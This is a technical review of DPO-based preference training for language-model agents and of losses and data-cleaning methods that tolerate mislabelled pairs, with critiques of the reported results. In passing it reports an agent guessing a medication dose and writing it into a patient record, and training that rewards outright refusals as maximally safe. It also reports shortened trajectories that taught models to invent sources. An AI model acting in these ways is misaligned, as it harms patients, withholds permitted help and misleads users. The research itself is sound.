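Chen and Yuille set β to 0.008, which gives an effective beta of about 0.0013 for a 40-token action and 0.0004 for a 400-token action. A shift of 0.05 per token then contributes 0.0025 to the margin for the shorter action and 0.008 for the longer one. The longer action therefore counts about three times as much, whereas it would count ten times as much with a fixed beta.

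These values are far below the usual 0.1. For a 40-token action, the difference in log-ratios would have to reach about 395 before the margin reached 0.5, so in practice every pair keeps a weight close to one half throughout training. This should limit the damage from mislabelled pairs, because they can't gain much weight relative to correct ones. But correct pairs don't lose much weight either, and a beta this small puts almost no limit on how far the policy may eventually move, so the SFT anchor and the limited amount of training have to restrain it.

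Chen and Yuille trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and averaged three runs for each result. One of their tests was the retail part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer over many turns:

| Method | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| ETO (DPO on whole trajectories) | 28.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| GRPO (online reinforcement learning) | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
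| Agentic-DPO | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |

For the largest model, Agentic-DPO did about as well as GRPO. One Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long.

ETO averaged 20.9% for the 9B model, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. Scores of about 9%, 21% and 33% would produce these figures, so one run could be far better than SFT and another far worse. Chen and Yuille attribute the spread to the high variance of learning from whole trajectories. That may be right, but ETO's standard deviation was below 3 points for the smaller models on this test and for all three sizes on the other benchmarks. With so few runs, one bad run could account for most of the 9B model's spread.

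Agentic-DPO's labels are still arbitrary when a task has more than one good next step. Choosing the most probable alternative may make this more common, because a capable student's most probable alternative is often a sensible action. On τ-bench, replies to the customer also count as actions. If the method compares replies by their text, two polite requests for the same postcode would form a pair with no real difference. Chen and Yuille did not measure how often such pairs occur or vary the share of wrong labels.

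### What training destroyed without the warm-up

To see which parts of the method mattered, Chen and Yuille removed them one at a time and tested the models on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 45.2% | – |
| SFT | 57.1% | 65.4% |
| SFT with varied formats | 83.4% | 72.4% |
| Agentic-DPO without SFT warm-up | 0.0% | 0.0% |
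| Agentic-DPO without SFT anchor | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Agentic-DPO without varied formats | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 76.5% |

Without the warm-up, both models scored zero in all three runs. The Qwen model had scored 45.2% before any of this training, so it could already write valid tool calls and often picked the right one. Training removed an ability that the model had at the start. (Chen and Yuille give no score for the released Gemma model, so the same comparison isn't possible there.)

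The parser rejected every output from the models trained without a warm-up. Chen and Yuille explain that the student drifted away from the required format before any preference signal could act. This explanation is incomplete for Qwen if they tested the released model in the same format, because something in the training must then have caused the drift. The rejected actions may be the cause. They are all valid tool calls, since the method discards invalid ones, so lowering their probability could also make the format less likely, especially in a model that has not yet learned it firmly. Training also raises the probability of the expert's action, which has the same format, but this may not offset the decrease.

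The SFT anchor should have counteracted this, because it trains the model on correctly formatted expert actions. If the researchers kept the anchor when they removed the warm-up, as the name of the experiment suggests, a score of exactly zero is surprising. A record of the number of valid outputs at each stage of training would help explain it.

A score of zero shows that training destroyed the models' output format, but not whether the models had forgotten which tool to use. A model that chose the right tool every time but left out a bracket would also score zero.

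Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation for the collapse. The same labelling rule led to 90.9% and 76.5% when the models had the warm-up, and neither case involved flipped labels. The result is strong evidence that this method needs supervised initialisation, but it does not by itself show that DPO on trajectories is sensitive to wrong labels. As in Xu and colleagues' code experiments, removing SFT changed the starting model, the reference model and the source of the rejected responses all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

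The run without the anchor may be more informative about DPO itself. SFT with varied formats, also used for the warm-up, reached 83.4% for Qwen and 72.4% for Gemma. Preference training without the anchor ended about ten points lower for both. So even after a good supervised start, the DPO loss alone seems to have made these models worse, and it helped only when supervised training continued alongside it.

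### Preference training or more supervised training

Since the anchor is SFT, Agentic-DPO gives the model more supervised training than the warm-up alone. Chen and Yuille prove that, in a simplified model with a separate score for each action, the anchor and the preference loss point in the same direction at the first update. Their combined push towards the expert has a strength of λ + β/2, where λ is the anchor's weight. With Chen and Yuille's settings this is 0.5 + 0.004, so the preference loss supplies less than 1% of the first update in the simplified model. Its share will change during training, and the real losses may be scaled differently, but its small initial share is a reason to question how much of the gain comes from extra SFT.

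The results for SFT are also uncertain. When Chen and Yuille changed the wording and format of the test questions, the Qwen model trained by SFT with varied formats scored 81.1% in their main results but about 61% in a breakdown by type of change. Agentic-DPO scored between 85% and 88% in both, so its lead over SFT could be modest or very large.

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that addresses the question on a different task. Its agents translate a problem into a formal program, send it to the logic solver Z3, read the result and revise the program before answering. A teacher model produced the training trajectories, and the researchers accepted those that reached the correct answer and included a meaningful check by the solver. SFT used the accepted trajectories. DPO then paired them with rejected ones, which had either failed or reached the right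 answer with weak support from the solver.

The experiments compared DPO with further SFT that used the same amount of compute. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 difficult problems, with four attempts at each.

| Training | Correct attempts | Problems solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 44.0% |

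DPO beats continued SFT by about one point on the first measure and shows no advantage on the second. With 1,000 problems, each figure in the second column has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the differences are too small to show which method is better. In the main evaluation of 7,254 problems, DPO improved on the SFT model by 0.5 to 1 point in correct attempts at all three model sizes, but that evaluation did not include continued SFT.

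Automatic checks supported these labels well but imperfectly. As Ganguly and colleagues note, a solver checks only the program it receives. An agent can mistranslate the problem into a program, get a valid result for the wrong question and still reach the correct answer, particularly on a multiple-choice test. DPO would then reinforce the faulty translation. The researchers filtered out programs that were trivial or made little use of the problem's text, which should catch some of these cases.

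### The same pairs from two starting models

In most experiments on initialisation, the preference pairs change along with the starting model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues came closer to holding the pairs fixed in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), a study of agents that answer questions about images by searching the web. They started with 6,196 machine-generated trajectories, many with failed searches and needless checks, and shortened them in several ways. Each pair had a shortened trajectory as the chosen response and its original as the rejected one, and both ended in the same answer.

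In Critical-Path, the crudest method, the researchers asked a language model which steps to delete. This gave 4,446 pairs. They ran DPO on these pairs starting from two versions of Qwen3-VL-30B, one trained with SFT on the original trajectories and the other on the shortened ones. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| SFT before DPO | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
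| Original trajectories | 48.4% | Training diverged |
| Shortened trajectories | 44.3% | 45.9% |

The first model had gone through SFT on this task and was the more accurate of the two, but its training broke down. Chen and colleagues report that the model's context overflowed, and they think the pairs pushed it too far from the kind of text it had learned to produce. The other model had already learned to write trajectories like the chosen ones, so DPO had to change it less. DPO's success may therefore depend less on how good the starting model is overall than on whether it already gives the chosen responses a reasonable probability.

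The labels in these pairs are also doubtful. Deleting steps sometimes removed facts that the agent cited later, and Chen and colleagues found that this taught models to invent sources. SFT on the shortened trajectories lowered accuracy by four points, so many of the "chosen" trajectories were probably worse training examples than the originals. Bad labels may have contributed to the failure, but they can't explain why only one of the two DPO runs diverged, since both used the same labels.

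The starting model doesn't fully explain the failure either. Chen and colleagues also made five sets of pairs with more careful methods, which mapped how later steps depended on earlier ones before removing or merging any. None of these sets made the model trained on the original trajectories diverge, and its accuracy after DPO ranged from 46.1% to 48.9%. The failure seems to have required both the Critical-Path pairs and a model unprepared for them. The sets also differed in size, from about 1,000 to 1,300 pairs, and the table reports a single run from each starting model.

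Both Critical-Path runs used a beta of 0.1 and added a supervised term on the chosen trajectory, similar to the anchor in Agentic-DPO. This term did not prevent the divergence. Overtraining is an unlikely cause, because the run that diverged made about one pass through the data, with 300 updates of 16 pairs each.

The rejected trajectory was usually the longer one, and the agents learned to produce shorter ones. With the more careful pairs, applying DPO to the model trained on original trajectories cut the average number of tokens per question from about 21,000 to between 4,000 and 5,000. Accuracy rose by up to three points on a set of very hard questions but fell by 4 to 11 points on MMSearch, a benchmark that depends on searching. The agents had probably learned to skip some useful searches as well as needless ones.

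### Safety training from instruction-tuned models

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, first published in March 2026) applied DPO to whole trajectories without any SFT on the task. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. One asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose.

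Plaut started from four published models already trained to follow instructions: Phi 4 (14 billion parameters) and the Instruct versions of Mistral NeMo (12 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They could do the tasks reasonably well, with average helpfulness scores between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 3. Their safety scores were only between 0.9 and 1.7, because they tended to act immediately when they should have gathered information first.

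Plaut ran 27 model configurations on every task, which gave 3,888 trajectories. Two other language models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The scores in a preference pair had to differ by at least 2 points, which excluded the close calls a judge is most likely to get wrong. For safety, this left 11,073 pairs from one judge and 13,380 from the other. Plaut trained a small set of added weights with DPO, using betas of 0.05 and 0.1, and masked the replies from the simulated tools.

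Training greatly improved the safety of all four models. Before training, the Qwen model guessed a new metformin dose and entered it in the patient's record, but afterwards it asked the user which dose to enter. The NeMo model gave similar results even though it had contributed no trajectories to the dataset, so the training did not depend on the model's own trajectories.

Plaut always tested a model with the judge that had not labelled its training pairs, so a model that had only learned one judge's quirks would show little improvement. This method can't rule out a bias that both judges share, which could come from the written instructions they both followed.

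The effect of the same helpfulness pairs also depended on the starting model. Plaut trained one group of models on helpfulness alone and another on safety, then helpfulness. Safety training alone had produced safer models than helpfulness training alone, and the second group kept 84% of that advantage. Plaut argues that the KL penalty can't explain this, even though the safety-trained model was that group's reference model, because the same penalty had allowed a large change during safety training. He can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

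Training on accurate labels that cover only one goal can still produce an agent that neglects another. An outright refusal usually gets the maximum safety score and a helpfulness score of zero. Across all the training runs, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a linear fit accounts for 77% of the variation. This pattern persisted when training used the average of the two scores, though that dataset was much smaller, with 2,093 or 3,580 pairs.

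Plaut's models and the Qwen model in Agentic-DPO's failed run all skipped SFT on the task, but only the Agentic-DPO model collapsed. The two tests handle formatting errors differently. ToolEmu prompts an agent again, up to five more times, if it doesn't give a valid action, whereas Agentic-DPO's parser rejects the output. Plaut's chosen trajectories also came from many models, and the pairs contrasted whole strategies, such as asking the user versus guessing. Plaut's study shows that an instruction-tuned model that can already use the tools may not need task-specific SFT before DPO. It does not test a model that has never learned to follow instructions.

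### Wrong labels and weak starting models together

None of these five studies varies both the share of wrong labels and the starting model in the same experiment. Shi and colleagues changed the quality of the rejected trajectories but always began with SFT. Chen and Yuille removed the warm-up but flipped no labels. Chen and colleagues compared two starting models on one set of doubtful pairs, but did not include a corrected version of that set. Ye and colleagues came closer, though with single responses, by testing three of the four combinations of good or bad starting models and reliable or unreliable judges.

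It is therefore unknown whether wrong labels do more damage to an agent that has had no SFT, but there are two reasons to expect that they would. In Im and Li's experiments on very short responses, models that separated the two kinds of prompt more clearly tolerated more flipped labels, and SFT on a task might improve that separation. Also, if an agent already follows the format unreliably, a smaller decline is enough to make its outputs unusable.

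A direct test would take one fixed set of trajectory pairs, flip 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels, and run DPO from the same model with and without SFT. It should count valid outputs separately from successful tasks, so that formatting errors aren't mistaken for poor decisions. Agentic-DPO without its warm-up would be a poor choice for the run without SFT, because it scores 0% even with the original labels, so flipping them couldn't lower its score. A short warm-up that makes most outputs valid but keeps the agent well below its best score would leave room to measure both effects.

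## Tests of corrected losses and cleaned data

A developer who suspects that some preference labels are wrong can change the DPO loss to allow for errors, or look for the mislabeled pairs and remove or relabel them before training. Both approaches depend on assumptions about the errors, and several methods work only if the errors are random.

### Losses that use the swapped label

Two simple corrections combine a pair's ordinary DPO loss with the loss it would have if its label were swapped. Both require the developer to assume a flip rate, e. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing by mixing the two losses:

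cDPO loss = (1 − e) · loss + e · swapped loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the swapped loss and rescale the result. They call their method robust DPO, or rDPO:

rDPO loss = [ (1 − e) · loss − e · swapped loss ] / (1 − 2e)

A pair with a margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.474, or 0.974 with the label swapped. If the assumed label-flip rate e is 0.2, cDPO gives 0.8 × 0.474 + 0.2 × 0.974 = 0.574, and rDPO gives (0.8 × 0.474 − 0.2 × 0.974) / 0.6 = 0.307.

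The rDPO loss for this pair is lower than the DPO loss because it corrects for flipped labels. Flipping the pair's label would raise its rDPO loss from 0.307 to 1.141. With one label in five flipped, the average rDPO loss is 0.8 × 0.307 + 0.2 × 1.141 = 0.474, which is the DPO loss with the correct label. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that these two values are always equal if the assumed flip rate is right.

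The effect on the optimum is similar. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels turned a true preference of 90% into an observed 74%. rDPO fits (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 90%, so its optimal margin is 2.20, the same as with clean labels. cDPO shrinks the preference a second time, to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or about 64%, which gives a margin of 0.59.

cDPO is more useful when each pair has a single label and the network can memorise it. DPO's margin then grows without limit, while cDPO's stops at 1.39 for an e of 0.2. A wrong label can do only limited damage, but cDPO also restrains learning from correct labels, as raising beta does. rDPO offers no such protection. Its loss on a memorised pair has no lower limit, and the weight of the pair never falls below e/(1 − 2e), which is one third in this example.

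Correcting the average loss also doesn't restore the information that the flips destroyed. For a simplified policy, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. The bound is 1.67 times as large as with clean labels at a flip rate of 20%, and 5 times as large at 40%. Because the bound is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, matching the clean bound takes about 2.8 times as much data at 20% and 25 times as much at 40%.

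### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, so a developer who uses rDPO has to estimate it. The table shows the results for the same pair, with a true preference of 90% and an actual flip rate of 20%.

| Assumed flip rate | Preference that rDPO fits | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
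| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110% | No limit |

Underestimating the noise rate leaves only some of the shrinkage in place, so the result is still better than plain DPO's. Overestimating it exaggerates the preference. At an assumed rate of 30%, rDPO tries to fit a preference above 100%, and the margin grows without limit no matter how many labels the pair has. Clear pairs reach this point first. At the same assumed rate, a pair with a true preference of 60% would still have a finite optimal margin of 0.62.

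*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) introduces another corrected loss, Unbiased DPO, and claims that models trained with it still learn the true preferences even if the developer overestimates the noise. In the calculation above, rDPO also keeps the better response ahead at any assumed noise rate below 50%. The paper's more valuable claim is that Unbiased DPO prevents overfitting to heavily mislabelled examples, a problem rDPO can make worse.

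Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on the film review task from the original DPO paper. They started from an SFT-trained GPT-2-large model and flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 updates, rDPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The corrected loss also improved a reward model for PPO, raising the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

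The conditions suited rDPO very well because the flips were random and the researchers had discarded pairs with similar scores. The test also doesn't mark reviews down for being too positive, so it doesn't penalise a loss that pushes the policy too far.

In a second test, they used Anthropic's dialogue data without adding flips. They tried four assumed flip rates for rDPO, and 10% worked best. Starting from an SFT version of Llama 2 7B, rDPO improved the win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. They also used 10% for cDPO, which might have done better with a rate tuned for it.

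### Training for the worst case

Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO avoid assuming a flip rate by using distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst data distribution within a set distance of the observed one. Dr. DPO (2025), from the β-DPO team, measures this distance by KL divergence and lets prompts, responses and labels vary.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that this makes training too cautious, because it guards against highly unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, varies only q, the probability that a label favours the first response. It shifts q by √(ρ · q(1 − q)) against the response the policy currently favours, where ρ sets the amount of caution.

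When q is 0.74, ρ is 0.1 and the policy favours the first response, DPO-PRO lowers q to 0.60, which reduces the optimal margin from 1.05 to 0.41. With the same ρ, the shift makes the optimal margin zero if q is between about 0.35 and 0.65, so the policy learns no preference from the most uncertain pairs.

DPO-PRO needs an estimate of q for each pair, which a developer can get by asking a judge several times or by converting reward model scores to probabilities. If a pair has just one label, q is 0 or 1, so the shift is zero and the method is identical to DPO.

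Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with SFT and then did preference training on UltraFeedback. They used a reward model to compute the preference probabilities and to compare the trained models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses. To simulate flipped preferences, they mixed each probability with its complement.

| Method | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Win rate, 60% flips |
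|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that DPO-PRO beats both baselines at every noise level on this measure, but at 30% it did worse than both. At 60%, most labels favour the worse response, and every mixed probability lies between 40% and 60%. With a ρ of 0.1, the optimal margin is therefore zero on every pair, so in theory the policy stays at the SFT model. DPO-PRO beats DPO at this level by not learning the reversed preferences, which doesn't show that it can recover the correct ones.

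Cautious losses can also do much worse than DPO when the labels are good. In another task, Llama 3 8B wrote formulas for deciding which women in a maternal health programme should get phone calls. A language model compared the outcomes with those of formulas from the training data. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% noise, DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. There is no obvious reason why worse labels would improve DPO-PRO by almost 29 points, so the results may vary a lot between runs.

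### Estimating which labels are wrong

RE-PO and PLC-DPO use the policy's own margin as evidence about each label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each annotator has a reliability, η, which is the share of that annotator's labels that are correct. For each batch, training has two steps:

1. Estimate the probability w that each label is correct. If the policy gives the label a probability of p, then w = pη / [ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ].
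2. Train the policy on w · loss + (1 − w) · swapped loss, and move η towards the average w of the annotator's labels.

If η is 0.8 and the policy gives a label a probability of 12%, the label has a 35% chance of being correct.

RE-PO reduces the effect of a suspicious label but doesn't reverse it, because the net weight in the direction of the label is w − p, which is positive whenever η is above one half. Cao and colleagues, however, write that for a wrong label, the swapped loss dominates and turns training towards the true preference.

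The next table compares the weights when the assumed flip rate is 20% and the policy has already learned to prefer the better response. A negative weight means training reduces the margin.

| Method | Correct label, margin 2 | Swapped label, margin 2 | Correct label, margin 5 | Swapped label, margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.19 | 0.79 |
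| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| RE-PO | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

rDPO increases the weight of wrong labels and relies on the more numerous correct ones to outweigh them. RE-PO lets the wrong labels fade out, but only after the policy has learned enough to contradict them.

Cao and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models on preference pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. They did not flip any preference labels and used one reliability value for the whole dataset. RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama. Label smoothing gained about one point or less over DPO, and rDPO scored below DPO, at 28.1% for Mistral and 37.3% for Llama.

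The seven-point gain for Mistral depended on starting η at 0.9. Starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. The researchers used the best setting for their main results, so some of the gain may come from tuning on the benchmark.

Cao and colleagues' experiment on MultiPref, a dataset labelled by 227 people, makes fuller use of the method because each person had a separate η. RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. To check the estimated reliabilities, they also added known amounts of noise to data for a small Qwen model and found that the estimates closely followed the true values. They did not use this experiment to measure the quality of the model's answers.

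PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, allows for three possibilities for each pair: the label is correct, the label is reversed, or neither response is clearly better. After a warm-up with plain DPO, it compares each margin with the average and spread of recent margins. A margin well above average suggests that the label is correct, one well below average suggests that it is reversed, and one near the average suggests a tie. The method then mixes the DPO loss, the swapped loss and a third loss that pulls the margin towards zero. The more clearly the evidence favours one possibility, the more this mixture replaces plain DPO.

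Unlike RE-PO, PLC-DPO can reverse the effect of a label. But it compares each pair's margin with the average, so it can treat a pair as suspect even when the policy ranks the two responses as the label does. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, the method put 27% of its total weight on the "reversed" possibility. With 30% flipped, it put 47% there. The original data surely had some errors, and the researchers warn against reading the weights as error rates, but the method probably treats many correct labels as suspect too.

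One test of robustness to label flips used an SFT version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A reward model compared the tested model's answers to 80 Vicuna prompts with those of a DPO model trained without added flips.

| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
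| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |

ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering. With only 80 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about five points, but PLC-DPO's lead over Dr. DPO and RE-PO is too large to be chance at the higher flip rates. (Cho and colleagues also tested a method they call rDPO, but they credit it to a different paper from Chowdhury and colleagues', so it may be a different loss.)

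When trained on the original UltraFeedback labels, without added flips, PLC-DPO won 60.7% of comparisons with DPO, averaged over three models and seven test sets. It did worse than DPO in some individual tests, including MT-Bench, where its win rate with the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 42.5%. Win rates also depended on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO's win rate was 61.4% with the reward model as judge and 56.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged a sample of 200 prompts.

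Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set, PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% against DPO, compared with 49.2% for RE-PO and 46.7% for ROPO. ROPO had done well on UltraFeedback, but its advantage did not carry over to the other datasets. Each method used one fixed recipe throughout, which may have hurt RE-PO because it is sensitive to its settings.

PLC-DPO also helped when the two responses in a pair had no real difference. After the researchers replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the same data 68.5% of the time. RE-PO, which has no category for ties, did so 51.6% of the time.

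### A benchmark of 13 cleaning methods

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, NeurIPS 2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data before training. Yeh and Li used Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They flipped no labels themselves, so the methods were tested on the faults already in the data.

Some methods find suspicious pairs by using GPT-4o to score both responses. Others use reward models, either models trained on the dataset itself or six public models that vote on each pair. The rest use rules of thumb, such as preferring complex prompts. Several methods have two versions, one that removes the suspicious pairs and one that flips their labels.

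Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on each version of the data, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO. GPT-4o compared each resulting model's answers to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the original data, and a reward model not used in the cleaning scored the answers. The table gives the average reward for some of the methods.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
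|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs whose labels contradicted the reward models' majority vote was the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets. Removal also gave a higher reward than flipping the labels in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Yeh and Li inspected 50 of these pairs in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as simple greetings or requests for product descriptions with no product information. Flipping a label doesn't fix a bad prompt, and some of the labels were already correct.

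Reversing labels did work for PLC-DPO, but Cho and colleagues had swapped many of the labels themselves, so reversal was the right correction. PLC-DPO also makes partial corrections and can treat a pair as a tie, whereas the flipping methods in the benchmark fully reverse every marked label.

Cleaning looks more successful when measured by win rate than by average reward, because Yeh and Li count ties as successes. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each has a "win-tie rate" of 65%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates above 50%, but only three raised the average reward.

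Removing wrong labels also doesn't explain all of the improvement. Keeping only the most complex prompts raised the reward on Anthropic's dialogues and PKU-SafeRLHF, even though this method doesn't involve checking labels. The cleaned data was also used for SFT, so higher-quality chosen responses may have improved the model before DPO began.

Removing the pairs marked by the majority vote also worked well with other training algorithms. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of eight algorithms and four datasets. The results were less consistent across models. With DPO, it helped all five models on Anthropic's dialogues and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three on UltraFeedback, whose labels are synthetic, and two on HelpSteer2.

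### Correcting the loss or cleaning the data

In Yeh and Li's tests, rDPO did worse than plain DPO on the original data for all four datasets, scoring 4.24, 3.66, 4.90 and 5.81, in the order of the table. Removing pairs by majority vote raised rDPO's scores to 5.39, 3.79, 6.04 and 6.16, which are still below plain DPO's scores on the original data.

If rDPO had already corrected for the bad pairs, removing them should not have helped much. The faults in these datasets are probably not random flips, though the low scores could also come from assuming too high a flip rate. rDPO's excellent result with 40% random flips is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on labels from a real judge.

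The majority vote had an advantage because it used six outside reward models, while rDPO used only the original labels. A developer who trusts those models could also use them to label the data from the start. The reward model that scored the answers may share some preferences with those six, which would exaggerate the benefit of the vote. GPT-4o's comparisons also favoured the cleaned data, and its judgments agreed well with human judgments on a sample of 50 dialogues.

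Nobody knows the correct labels in these datasets, so the benchmark can't show how many wrong labels each method found or how many correct ones it removed. A stronger test would add known random label flips to one copy of a dataset and known biased errors to another, then compare the corrected losses and cleaning methods on both.

### Biased judges and poor starting models

The repairs have different effects on different faults. The entries for random flips are based partly on experiments, while most of the others are based on how the methods work.

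| Repair | Random flips | Systematic error | Poor starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Limits the damage | Weakens the learned bias | No help |
| rDPO | Corrects them on average if the rate is right | Can strengthen the bias | No help |
| DPO-PRO | Weakens learning from uncertain pairs | Helps only where the judge is unsure | No help |
| RE-PO and PLC-DPO | Help once the policy is mostly right | Can mistake correct labels for errors | May fail |
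| Removal by outside judges | Helps if the judges are accurate | Helps if they don't share the bias | May help if SFT uses the cleaned data |

The egg example shows how rDPO can strengthen a bias. With the length-biased judge's labels, DPO's optimal margin for the correct answer is −1.10. If the developer sets the flip rate to the judge's overall error rate of 8%, the margin becomes −1.37 with rDPO and −0.90 with cDPO, so the model still learns the wrong preference with either loss.

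RE-PO and PLC-DPO can fail in a different way when most labels favour long answers. The policy learns that preference, so a label that correctly favours a short answer looks like an error. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead their method when the policy and reference model share systematic errors. If several judges label the data, RE-PO may reduce the problem by giving a biased judge a low reliability when most of the others disagree with it, but this doesn't work if they all favour long answers.

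None of these losses can give a weak starting model the ability to write good responses. The methods that estimate label errors may even make matters worse, because their estimates depend on the policy. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could give wrong labels high confidence if the starting model were badly misaligned, and all their experiments began with instruction-tuned models. rDPO's guarantee requires the starting SFT model's responses to cover the features that matter for the task.

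A poor starting model needs better supervised training, such as iterative label refinement or the SFT term in Agentic-DPO's loss. Cleaning the preference data can help if the SFT examples come from the same data and good responses remain after the bad ones are removed.
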